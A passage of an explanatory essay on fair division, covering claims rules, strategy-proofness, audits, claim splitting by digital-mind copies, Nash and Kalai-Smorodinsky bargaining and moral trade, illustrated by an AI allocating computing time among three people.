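Computer scientists already use equal awards to divide a single resource, and call it max-min fairness. But computing jobs need memory as well as processors, and different jobs need them in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to several resources. In a talk on the method, Ghodsi and colleagues start with the single-resource case, in which three users share a processor. One wants no more than 20% of it, so that user gets 20% and the others get 40% each.

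With several resources, the method looks at each user's dominant share, which is the largest fraction of any one resource that the user receives. It then makes these shares as equal as possible. In their main example, a computer cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

- The memory-heavy user runs tasks that each need 1 processor and 4 GB. One task takes 11% of the processors and 22% of the memory, so memory is this user's dominant resource.
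- The processor-heavy user runs tasks that each need 3 processors and 1 GB. One task takes 33% of the processors and about 6% of the memory, so processors are the dominant resource.

The memory-heavy user runs three tasks, using 12 GB, and the processor-heavy user runs two, using 6 processors. Each has a dominant share of two thirds. Neither can run another task because all 9 processors are busy, although 4 GB of memory is free.

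This calculation assumes that both users are insatiable and would always like to run more tasks. If the memory-heavy user wanted to run only one task, the other user could have the remaining 8 processors. Both users also run more tasks than they would if the cluster were divided in half, which would let the memory-heavy user run 2.25 tasks and the processor-heavy user 1.5. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) attributes the method's wide adoption to this and a few similar properties, including that nobody would prefer another user's allocation. Volcano, a scheduler for computer clusters, offers the method for jobs that need different mixes of processors, memory and graphics chips.

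*2-Dominant Resource Fairness* (Jiang and Wu, 2019) discusses the criticism that the method considers only one resource for each user. Suppose two users each need 3 processors per task, but one needs 1 GB of memory and the other needs 6 GB. Both tasks have a dominant share of one third, so the method lets both users run the same number of tasks, even though one uses six times as much memory.

Increasing the total supply can also leave a user worse off under this method. If the cluster's memory doubled to 36 GB, each memory-heavy task would use a smaller fraction of it. Equalising the dominant shares would then give the memory-heavy user 4.5 tasks and reduce the processor-heavy user from 2 tasks to 1.5. Range normalisation had a similar flaw.

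### What the sizes of claims leave out

The equal awards rule avoids comparing people's utilities by ignoring how much good each unit does. This protects Ana and Ben from a utility monster, which would get 60 of the 100 units however much it gained from each unit. But the rule also gives only 60 units to Chappell's negative monster, the person in agony who would need all 100 to recover. That person would still have a well-being of −40, while Ana and Ben would get everything they wanted.

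The rule can be wasteful even when nobody is in such distress. Suppose Cora had the bounded utility function 1 − e^(−x), which hardly rises after the first ten units. The AI would still treat her as claiming the whole stock. With 40 units, she and Ben would get 15 each. Moving five of hers to Ben would lower her utility by less than 0.005% of its maximum and give him a sixth of what he needs. If Ben's job achieved nothing until he had all 30 units, his 15 would be wasted.

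An AI could correct such cases by using information about how much people gain, and Thomson lists utility functions among the possible additions to the basic model. That would bring back the problem of comparing utilities, though perhaps in a milder form, because the AI doesn't need a precise scale to see that Cora would barely notice losing five units. It could use equal awards by default and depart from them only when one person would clearly gain much more than another would lose.

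Applying these rules also means assuming that every claim is legitimate and of the same kind. That is reasonable for creditors, because a court can check their contracts and all the debts are in money, but much less clearly so for people who simply want computing time. A stranger with no connection to the AI could ask for all 100 units and, under equal awards, receive as much as Cora. Ben might have a claim because he paid for part of the computer, and Ana because of a promise, but the formulas would treat 30 units claimed for either reason the same way. Before the AI can use any of these rules, someone has to decide who may make a claim, what supports it, and whether a person with an unlimited want has a claim to the whole stock or only to the part they have some right to.

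## Exaggerated claims and multiplied claimants

Each division rule starts from what people claim, and Cora gets the most because she asks for the most. Ana and Ben could also say that they want everything, just as people who rate an AI system's answers can exaggerate to steer its training. Economists usually require that a rule never give someone less for claiming more, which *Claims Problems* (2014) calls claims monotonicity. So people have little reason not to exaggerate unless someone checks their claims or requires them to give something up to make them.

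Suppose Ben honestly claims 30 of the 100 units and Cora claims all 100. Ana needs 10 units, but under most rules she has to claim more than that to get them:

| Rule | Ana's award if she claims 10 | Claim that would get her 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 7.1 | 14.4 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 30 |
| Talmud | 5 | 20 |
| Equal awards | 10 | 10 |

If Ben exaggerates as well, Ana has to raise her claim again. Only equal awards gives her no reason to start.

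### When nobody gains by lying

A theorem in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) shows that this is not a coincidence. Sprumont imagined a group sharing a fixed amount of work, with pay in proportion to the work each person does. Everyone has single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have an ideal amount of work, called their peak, and like a share less the further it is above or below that peak.

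The uniform rule gives everyone their peak, within limits that are the same for all. If the peaks add up to more than there is to share, nobody gets more than a common cap. If they add up to less, nobody gets less than a common floor. With 100 hours of work and peaks of 10, 30 and 40 hours, the floor is 30, so the three people work 30, 30 and 40 hours. Sprumont proved that this is the only rule with three properties:

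- *Efficiency.* If the peaks add up to too much, nobody gets more than their peak. If they add up to too little, nobody gets less.
- *Anonymity.* If people swap preferences, they swap awards.
- *Strategy-proofness.* Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

Cora's preference fits the theorem because her peak is the whole stock. The peaks then always add up to at least the stock, so the uniform rule gives the same division as constrained equal awards. Ana's preference fits less exactly, because the theorem assumes that an eleventh unit would make her worse off and it doesn't, but she still can't gain by lying.

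Ana and Ben already have all they want with awards of 10 and 30. Cora gets 60 and would like more, but a larger claim would leave the cap at 60, and claiming less than 60 would reduce her award.

Dropping any one of the three properties allows other rules. An equal split gives nobody a reason to lie, but it wastes units on Ana. Proportional division is efficient and anonymous but rewards exaggeration. A queue, in which people take what they want in turn, is efficient and strategy-proof but favours whoever is at the front. Sprumont also showed that the theorem still holds if we replace anonymity with the condition that nobody prefers another person's award to their own.

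Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when a vote has more than two possible outcomes, the only strategy-proof voting rules are dictatorships. Other strategy-proof rules exist when preferences are single-peaked, but not everyone's are. A computing job might run well on 10 units or on 40 but badly on 25, so its owner's preferences would have two peaks. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) proves that once such preferences are allowed, no efficient and strategy-proof rule can guarantee everyone an award they like at least as much as an equal share. *Maximal domain of preferences in the division problem*, by Massó and Neme, works out how far preferences can depart from a single peak before no rule can have a similar set of properties.

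### Wanting more than one is owed

The theorem is about what people want, and people often want more than they are owed. Suppose Ben paid for 30% of the computer, so he is owed 30 units, but he can sell any extra he gets. If the AI uses equal awards and Ben falsely says he is owed 100, he and Cora get 45 each. If Ana can sell units too and tells the same lie, all three get 33⅓ each.

Sprumont's theorem still applies to what the three people want, but all their peaks are now at 100 units, so the uniform rule splits the stock equally, whatever each is owed. A market in computing time can make almost anyone insatiable, because people rarely run out of uses for money. The AI could forbid people to sell their units, but that would prevent trades that benefit both sides.

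When nobody can check claims, the choice of division rule may hardly matter. *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems* (Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus, 2012) studies a game in which people choose what to claim and a rule then divides the stock. If the rule uses up the stock, treats equal claims equally and never gives a smaller claim a larger award, everyone gets the same amount in every equilibrium in which people don't randomise.

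Someone who gets less than an equal share can raise their claim to the maximum allowed. Nobody then has a larger claim, so nobody gets a larger award, and this person must get at least an equal share. In equilibrium nobody can gain by changing their claim, so everyone gets exactly an equal share. Proportional division, equal losses and the Talmud rule would all give Ana, Ben and Cora 33⅓ units each, however different their real claims were.

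Ashlagi and colleagues also replaced the condition about larger and smaller claims with claims monotonicity. Equal division still follows with up to three people, but with four or more it also requires the assumption that nobody can change other people's awards without changing their own.

### Paying for audits

If claims can be checked, the AI can use audits and fines to keep people honest. Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, asks which rule for dividing a stock needs the fewest audits. In the model, everyone has a small claim that they can prove, and some people are also owed a further amount that only they know about. An authority audits some of the people who report the larger claim. An audit always reveals the truth, and the authority then cuts any false claim to its proper size, fines the liar and divides the stock.

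In Ertemel's two-person example, Ana and Ben can each prove a claim to 1 unit and may be owed 3. The stock is 4 units, and the fine for lying is worth 1 unit. Suppose Ana is owed only 1 and Ben reports 3. If she is honest, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If she also reports 3, each gets 2, unless the authority catches her, in which case she gets 1 and pays the fine, leaving her with a net of 0. With a 50% chance of an audit, lying is worth an average of 2 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 1, the same as honesty.

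This calculation assumes that Ben is honest. If he is lying too and the authority tosses a separate coin for each of them, there are four equally likely results:

| Whom the authority audits | Ana's payoff from lying |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 |
| Only Ben | 3 |
| Only Ana | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

Lying is now worth 1.25 on average, because catching Ben frees units for Ana. The authority can fix this by tossing one coin and auditing either both or neither. Lying is then worth 1 again, and the average number of audits is still one.

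Proportional division would give the same awards in this example, but it does worse with a stock of 3 units. Suppose Ben honestly reports 1 and Ana, who is also owed 1, reports 3. Equal awards would give her 2 units and proportional division 2.25. The authority would have to audit her with probability at least 5/9 under proportional division, compared with 1/2 under equal awards. Equal awards does better because it meets small claims in full, which leaves as little as possible for people who exaggerate.

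Ertemel proves that, among rules that treat equal claims equally, never give anyone more than they claim and don't waste units, only equal awards minimizes the expected number of audits whatever people report. A larger fine reduces the number of audits without changing which rule is best. In the example with a stock of 4, a 10% chance of an audit would be enough if the fine were 9 units instead of 1. The result depends on perfect audits and on everyone having the same two possible claims, so it does not directly cover claims of 10, 30 and 100. Ertemel accepts that other rules may do better when claims vary more or audits make mistakes.

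### Paying to prove an honest claim

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026), published the same month, is less favourable to equal awards. In its model, claimants pay a fixed rate for each unit they claim. Claiming a unit they are owed costs money because they have to gather evidence and hire lawyers, and claiming a false unit costs at least as much because of investigations and penalties. Claimants are honest if claiming another true unit always raises their award by at least its cost, and claiming a false one never raises it by more than its cost.

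Under equal awards, each unit claimed adds a whole unit to the award up to the cap and nothing beyond it. If Cora is owed 100 units and has to pay anything to prove them, she will claim only 60. A false unit below the cap is worth claiming unless it costs at least a whole unit. Proportional division has the same weakness, because a further unit claimed can add almost nothing or almost a whole unit, depending on the other claims. Both rules therefore guarantee truthful claims only if honest proof is free and each false unit costs at least 1. With three or more claimants, equal losses also requires honest proof to be free, because a small claim may earn nothing.

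No rule can avoid this problem completely. Suppose three people share 100 units:

1. If each claims 100, somebody gets 33⅓ or less. That person's claim has added at most a third of a unit, on average, for each unit claimed, so proof must cost no more than 1/3 per unit.
2. If each claims 50, somebody gets 33⅓ or more. That claim has added at least two thirds of a unit for each unit claimed, so false claims must cost at least 2/3 per unit.

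With n people, the limits are 1/n for true claims and 1 − 1/n for false ones. One rule in the Talmud family works for every pair of costs within these limits. It is the same as the Talmud rule, except that it switches from equal awards to equal losses when everyone has 1/n of their claim instead of half. For two people, it is the contested garment rule, under which each further unit claimed adds exactly half a unit to the claimant's award.

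This tolerance disadvantages people with small claims. The rule would give Ana 3⅓ units, Ben 13⅓ and Cora 83⅓, so Ana would get only a third of what she needs. Proving claims also uses up resources, even when nobody lies. If proving each unit claimed used the equivalent of 0.1 units, Ana, Ben and Cora would use the equivalent of 14 units to prove claims totalling 140. At the highest rate the rule tolerates, three people who were each owed the whole stock would use resources equal in value to the stock to prove their claims.

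The two papers are compatible because different people pay for the checking in each. In Ertemel's model, the authority pays for audits, honest claimants pay nothing, and the aim is to keep the number of audits low. In Zumer and colleagues' model, claimants pay for their own proof, and the aim is to find the rule that stays truthful over the widest range of costs. Both papers find that equal awards can be truthful when honest people pay nothing. An AI is closer to Ertemel's case if it can read the computer's records and see who paid for what, and closer to Zumer and colleagues' case if it asks everyone for documents that take days to prepare.

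The problem with equal awards may also be less serious than it sounds. Zumer and colleagues consider understated claims as undesirable as false ones. But if Cora claims 60 units instead of 100, the awards are still 10, 30 and 60, and she doesn't have to prove the other 40. She does have to know where the cap will be, though. If she guesses 50, she loses 10 units that nobody else has claimed. The AI could collect provisional claims first and tell her the likely cap before she gathers any evidence.

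### Splitting one claim into several

An audit of how much each claimant is owed may not reveal that several of them are the same person. Suppose Cora poses as four people who each claim 25 units. Under equal awards, Ana still gets her 10 units, and Ben and the four Coras split the other 90 equally, getting 18 each. Cora's total rises from 60 to 72, and Ben's award falls from 30 to 18.

The effect depends on the rule and on whether the four share her claim or each claim the whole stock:

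| Rule | Cora's award as one person | Total if four people claim 25 each | Total if four people claim 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 71.4 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Equal awards | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Equal losses | 85 | 73.3 | 100 |
| Talmud | 80 | 72 | 80 |

Equal losses discourages splitting but rewards merging. Ana and Ben get 0 and 15 units separately, but they would get 20 between them if they posed as one person with a claim of 40. The Talmud rule is safe with the numbers in the table, but not with all numbers. If a second person with the same claim as Cora joined, she and Cora would each get 40 units, and Cora could raise her total to 50 by posing as four people who claim 25 each.

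Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that, under a few mild conditions, proportional division is the only rule under which splitting and merging claims never changes a group's total award. Zumer and colleagues list the conditions as symmetry, continuity, using up the stock, and ignoring people with no claim. In the example, the claims of 10, 30 and 100 can be split into 14 claims of 10. Symmetry requires all 14 to get the same amount, about 7.1 units each. If merging them again can't change anyone's total, Ana must get about 7.1 units, Ben three times as much and Cora ten times as much, which is the proportional division. Continuity extends the argument to claims that can't all be split into parts of the same size.

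Later work treats splitting and merging separately. Schlegel and *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) each study a large family of rules and find that only the proportional rule resists both. Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar show in *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* that equal awards is the only rule that satisfies both a strong form of resistance to merging and one further condition. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) consider groups whose members shift parts of their claims to one another, and characterise the rules under which this never raises the group's total award, in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*.

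Proportional division is also the rule that gave Cora 96 units when she raised her claim to 1,000. So no rule that meets O'Neill's conditions resists splitting, merging and inflated claims all at once. In fact, splitting and inflation are enough to cause a conflict, even if merging is ignored. Suppose a rule treats equal claims equally and ignores any part of a claim above the stock, so that inflating a claim beyond the stock is useless:

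1. Ben claims 100 units and Cora claims 200. The rule treats both claims as 100, so each gets 50.
2. Cora splits into two people who claim 100 each. There are now three equal claims, so each person gets 33⅓, and Cora's total rises to 66⅔.

Limiting the two Coras to a joint claim of 100 units would not block this, because under equal awards they would still get 66⅔ between them if they claimed 50 each. To remove the advantage, the AI has to find out that they are the same person and treat them as one claimant.

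### Minds that can make copies of themselves

Humans who split a claim usually do it by opening fake accounts, but a digital mind could create real claimants who want exactly what it wants. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such minds might multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, at which point their claims to public support would be "effectively insatiable". An anonymous rule, which ignores who the claimants are, can't help because it can't treat four copies of one mind differently from four strangers with the same claims. Any remedy has to consider where the claimants came from.

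One remedy, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest for votes, is for copies to share a single entitlement. They argue that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would probably change our constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making people share their voting power with their copies. Votes matter here because a majority could control transfer payments and property law, so copies who did badly under a division rule could vote to replace it. If the same remedy were applied to computing time, four copies of Cora would get 15 units each and Ben would keep his 30.

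A copy could reasonably ask why she gets half as much as Ben. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If the four Coras are one person, 60 units is that person's whole share and nobody has lost anything. If they are four people, each has her own claim. Each copy may remember deciding to be copied, but a new person is no more responsible for a decision made before she existed than a child is for being born.

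Sharing also leaves each copy with less after every doubling. After ten doublings, 1,024 copies would have less than 0.06 units each, which might not be enough to keep them running.

A quota restricts copying in advance so that every mind that exists can have a full share. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, since a few determined parents could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. If we would accept that restriction for humans, it is not unfair to apply it to digital minds with the same ability. The burden falls on those who want to make copies, not on the copies. However, a quota based on current numbers would reward whoever multiplied first.

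If the quota limits how many copies can exist at once, Cora would have a reason to delete old copies and replace them with improved versions. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could produce huge numbers of short lives in this way, and that minds facing early deletion might have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

They also suggest requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to cover their offspring's needs. If each copy needed 10 units, Cora could set aside 10 of her 60 for each one. She could make five copies, keep 10 units for herself and take nothing from Ana or Ben. This seems fairer to the copies than dividing a fixed share afterwards, because each is sure to have enough. But only minds with plenty of resources could reproduce, and the bond may be too small if computing time becomes more expensive.

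A bond covers the needs of Cora's copies, but they would inherit her wish for more. If they could also claim units from the common stock, Ben would be no better protected than before. The AI would have to rule either that the bond settles the copies' claims or that they share any further claim with Cora.

All of these remedies also depend on reliable records of who copied whom, and on a decision about how long copies should count as one claimant. Two copies who have lived apart for decades may have little in common beyond their origin, so treating them as one would be hard to justify. But if the AI counted copies separately after a year, Cora could get her extra 12 units by waiting.

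## Bargaining and trade between satiable and insatiable parties

Under the rules so far, someone in charge decides how to divide the stock. Bargaining theory models what people would agree to if any of them could refuse, and what each would have if someone refused. It doesn't require a common scale of utility, so an AI could use it to work out a deal for everyone without first deciding what one of Cora's units is worth.

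### The product of gains

John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It picks the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains, where a gain is a party's utility with the deal minus its utility without it. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small items that they value differently. Under the rule, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball that he gives Jack under the rule, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

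Nash's rule picks the same deal whatever scale we use for a person's utilities. If we multiplied all of Jack's utilities by 1,000, every product would be 1,000 times larger, so the same deal would still have the largest. Adding a constant to his utilities changes nothing either, because it raises his utility equally with and without the deal. In the first section, Ben got 30 units or none depending on whether the AI valued each of Cora's units at 0.01 or 0.05. Under Nash's rule, both values lead to the same division.

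Suppose a satiable person and Cora bargain over a stock of size 1, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The satiable person needs a share s, and every part of it helps them equally. If that person gets x, up to s, Cora gets 1 − x, and the product of their gains is proportional to x(1 − x). This product rises until x reaches one half, so the bargain that maximizes it gives the satiable person all of s if s is less than half the stock, and exactly half if s is more. Bargaining separately with Cora over 100 units, Ana would get the 10 she needs and Ben the 30 he needs. If Ben needed 90, he would get 50.

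When all three people bargain, the AI maximises the product of their gains. Moving a little from someone who has more to someone who has less and still has an unmet need raises that product, so the awards are 10, 30 and 60. For preferences like these, Nash's rule gives the same division as constrained equal awards.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The choice of utility scale must not matter. No other deal may be better for both parties. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. And if they would agree on a certain deal, removing other options must not change the agreement. These conditions settle the division between Ana and Cora as follows:

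1. Rescale their utilities so that each has a utility of 1 when Ana gets 10 units and Cora gets 90.
2. No other division gives them a total above 2. Taking a unit from Ana costs her 1/10 and gives Cora only 1/90, while an eleventh unit does nothing for Ana.
3. Imagine that they could choose any two utilities that add up to 2 or less. Their positions would be symmetrical, so they would have to agree on 1 each.
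4. Their real options are only some of these, but they include 1 each. Removing the others can't change the agreement, so Ana gets 10 units and Cora gets 90.

### What falling marginal utility costs

Nash's rule is less favorable to people whose gains shrink gradually. Suppose Ben's utility is the square root of his share, so he always wants more but cares less about each further unit. If he and Cora split the stock equally, moving 1% of it to her would lower his utility by about 1% and raise hers by 2%, which increases the product of their utilities. The product is largest when Ben has a third of the stock. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, does the same calculation for a country negotiating its tariff rate with the European Union. Kıbrıs also reports that a party generally does better under this rule when its opponent becomes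 more averse to risk. Ben has more to fear from a breakdown in negotiations than Cora does, because the first part of his share matters most to him.

The loss can be much larger than this. With the bounded function 1 − e^(−x) from the second section, where x is the number of units, Ben would get only about 4.6 of the 100 units and Cora would get the other 95.4. Although Ben is insatiable, he would get less than half of what Ana gets from Cora in the same position. This is less unfair than it looks, because 4.6 units already give him 99% of the utility that any amount could. He has a stronger complaint with the square root function, since a third of the stock gives him only 58% of the utility of having it all.

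Ben can avoid the loss by hiding how quickly his gains shrink. If the AI knows only that everyone prefers more to less, each person does best to report that every unit is worth as much to them as the one before. If they are dividing a single good and all report this, they get equal shares. An AI that used Nash's rule would therefore reward people for reporting preferences like Cora's.

### Equal fractions of the best outcome

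Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's condition about removing options because it can make a person worse off when the options improve. Suppose Ana and Cora can choose among three schedules, or draw lots between them. One gives Cora her best outcome and Ana nothing, one does the reverse, and the third gives each of them 75% of her best outcome. Nash's rule picks the third. If a fourth schedule becomes available that gives Ana 100% and Cora 70%, Nash's rule switches to it. Cora then loses 5 percentage points, even though she could now have at least as much as before for any given level of satisfaction for Ana.

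The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With the fourth schedule available, Ana and Cora would draw lots between it and the schedule that gives Cora everything, and each could expect about 77% of their maximum gain.

Cora, who is insatiable, shares a stock of size 1 with a satiable person who needs only s. If that person receives x, they get a fraction x/s of what they need, and Cora gets a fraction 1 − x of the stock. The two fractions are equal when x = s/(1 + s). The table compares this division with those under Nash's rule and range normalisation, the latter of which gives the satiable person everything they need.

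| Share the satiable person needs | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.231 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.9 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule never fully satisfies Ana, because Cora always falls short of her best outcome and the rule makes both fall short by the same proportion. With all three people, Ana gets 7.1 units, Ben 21.4 and Cora 71.4, the same as under proportional division when Cora claims exactly the whole stock. Ana's shortfall shrinks as the stock grows. If only she and Cora shared it, Ana would get 9.1 of her 10 units from a stock of 100 and 9.9 from a stock of 1,000. If Ben's utility is the square root of his share, the rule gives him 38%, compared with a third under Nash's rule.

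Both rules take account of Cora's preferences without letting her have everything. For an AI dividing computing time, Nash's rule seems better when a job needs a definite number of units, since Cora's ability to imagine having more doesn't make Ana's need less important.

### What happens if talks fail

Both rules depend on what the parties would have without a deal. Suppose Ben and Cora are sharing 100 units and Cora already controls 60 of them. Only the other 40 are left to bargain over, so Nash's rule gives Ben 20 units instead of 30. If Cora controlled 90, he would get 5, even though his need is the same in each case.

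Threats can have the same effect. Suppose Ben has a machine that gives him 20 units and Cora has one that gives her 60. If they link the machines, they get 100 units in total and split the extra 20 equally, so Ben gets 30. If Cora could credibly threaten to wreck Ben's machine if the talks failed, his fallback would be zero, and an equal split of the extra 40 would leave him with 20. The threat would reduce his share by 10 units without being carried out.

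Rawls held that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over time, and that "threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to answer Rawls while keeping Nash's framework. In its version, the parties choose their fallback positions by a moral rule and treat them as rights, which equalises their bargaining power.

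An AI that controls the stock could do something similar by deciding what each person would get if they failed to agree. In the original example, everyone starts from zero, regardless of what they could have seized, and the awards are 10, 30 and 60. But the designer then has to justify that starting point without help from bargaining theory, which takes it as given. Some fair-sounding starting points also make Nash's rule unusable. If everyone's fallback were an equal share of 33⅓ units, Ana and Ben would already have all they need. Since they would have nothing to gain, every product would be zero, and Nash's rule could not rank the possible divisions. Ana and Ben could give Cora their spare units for nothing or ask for something else in return.

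### The 99.99% compromise

A party that needs little and a party that always wants more can often both come close to their best outcomes. Shulman and Bostrom give an extreme example involving humans and super-beneficiaries, the digital minds that could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do. They compare three policies:

- *A.* Humans get all resources.
- *B.* Super-beneficiaries get all resources.
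- *C.* Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Suppose digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this split about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might consider it more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% would far exceed everything people have now. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, 0.01% of them is 2 million galaxies.

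C also looks better to both sides than a struggle for everything. Suppose each side thinks the other's favourite policy is worthless. Humans who think C is 90% as good as A should accept it unless they have more than a 90% chance of getting A, and utilitarians should accept it unless they have more than a 99.99% chance of getting B. Both sides can't have odds that good, because the chances of A and B can't add up to more than 100%.

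The 90% figure depends on human wants levelling off quickly. With logarithmic utility, every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of utility, and C leaves humans four tenfold increases short of A. C would be 90% as good as A only if A gave humans forty tenfold increases over today's wealth. But if one galaxy could give people everything they wanted, C would be just as good as A.

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making the arrangement last. Once super-beneficiaries controlled nearly everything, a simple utilitarian would see a reason to take the last 0.01%. One suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who design later generations to want the same. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with the common view that societies may protect minorities who are expensive to support, including elderly people, white rhinos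 and the British royal family. They also note that designing minds to consent may be objectionable, since many people would object to engineering children's genes for the same purpose. Still, keeping a promise to leave humans 0.01% takes far fewer resources than keeping a promise to leave them half, so the super-beneficiaries have less reason to break it.

### Trade between moral views

Forethought applies the same reasoning to people who disagree about morality. Suppose most people think a pleasant society in the Milky Way would achieve nearly all possible value, while a small group of total utilitarians wants to fill every other reachable galaxy with happy lives. Both groups can get almost exactly what they want. Trade can also help when neither side is easily satisfied, as long as they value different things. One group might want rocky planets, nearby stars, or earlier access to resources,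 while another doesn't mind which resources it gets or when.

Two groups with linear views usually have much less to offer each other. If each controls half the galaxies and wants as many as possible devoted to its own ideal, every galaxy one gains is a loss to the other. They could do better if the same resources served both ideals. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might create beings who are blissful and wise. If such beings achieved 80% of the possible value by each group's standard, both groups would do better than the 50% they would get by using their galaxies separately. Forethought doubts that many linear views can combine like this, because each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific. Similar views may even have less to trade than different ones. For example, a religious group might make a better deal with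 an environmentalist than with worshippers of a rival god, because the two religious groups can't share a ceremony.

How much people with a linear view achieve therefore depends mostly on what they control before any trade. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, such people might make up about one in 100 of those with roughly linear preferences, because most people's preferences are not linear. This larger share could shrink as other people become rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants.

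The timing of the deal matters for the same reason. Today, a bargain that gives people the goods they tire of quickly might satisfy them almost completely, but once they are very rich, they may bargain like Cora.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives smaller examples that people could try now. It defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty, so he becomes a vegetarian in exchange for her giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they value more.

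People who want opposite things can still trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the donations would cancel out, both should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can work even if each believes their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca would then value the two donations together at $500 to her campaign, so she should agree if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

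Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Escrow payments can deal with the first problem, but no contract can show what Paul would have done without the deal. Someone could even start eating meat in the hope that a person like Victoria would pay him to stop. As with the threat to Ben's machine, he would profit by making the outcome without a deal worse for the other side.

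People may be surprisingly willing to make such trades. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans on deals in which donors to opposing political causes would send their money to a neutral one instead. Large majorities were open to these deals, though more so for party politics than for abortion. People with stronger views were less willing, and their biggest practical worry was whether they could trust the other side. Mentioning that legislators trade votes, which Pelc expected to make the idea seem normal, made people less willing.

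An AI could reduce the trust problem by checking that both sides had done what they promised, though it would still have to guess what they would have done otherwise. It would also have to consider people outside the deal. Ord points out that a moral trade is sure to be an improvement only by the standards of those who make it.

### When threats destroy the gains

The ability to bargain also allows extortion. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he agrees, he may think the world would have been better without her.

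Threats that people carry out could do enormous damage. Suppose the harm from one unit of resources used cruelly outweighs the good from 100 units used well. If people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm exceeds the good from the other 99%, and the world is worse than nothing. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. A legal system might prevent this, but Forethought is not sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last. Shulman and Bostrom think that any compromise should limit the efficient production of suffering, even at some cost to humans.

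Linear preferences also make fighting more attractive. In the earlier example from *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a party could keep half of a stock that grows a thousandfold or try to seize 90% of it. If a failed attack left the attacker no better off than today, the attack would need at least a 92% chance of success to be worthwhile with logarithmic utility, but only 56% with linear utility. Drexler adds that attempts to grab much more than a fair share provoke resistance, while proposals that look fair attract support. He also thinks strong defences could keep a poorer party safe from a richer one. The 0.01% set aside for humans would depend on such protection.

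### Deals that nobody made

A person who is unsure which moral view is correct faces a similar problem when deciding alone. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that the person imagine a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and trade votes, and the person does what the delegates decide. One could model the bargaining with the weighted version of Nash's rule that Kıbrıs describes for parties with unequal power. A view with 1% of the delegates would then get up to 1% of the resources when facing a linear view, so if it needed only 0.01%, it would be fully satisfied. However, Ord notes that moral uncertainty has no equivalent of the default option in a real trade. Without one, it is unclear what starting point to measure the delegates' gains from.

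In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Wei Dai used this kind of bargaining to argue that an unbounded view should have little influence over what we do. The argument is that a total utilitarian should have traded away power in universes like ours for power in much larger ones, and might therefore behave as if the deal had happened.

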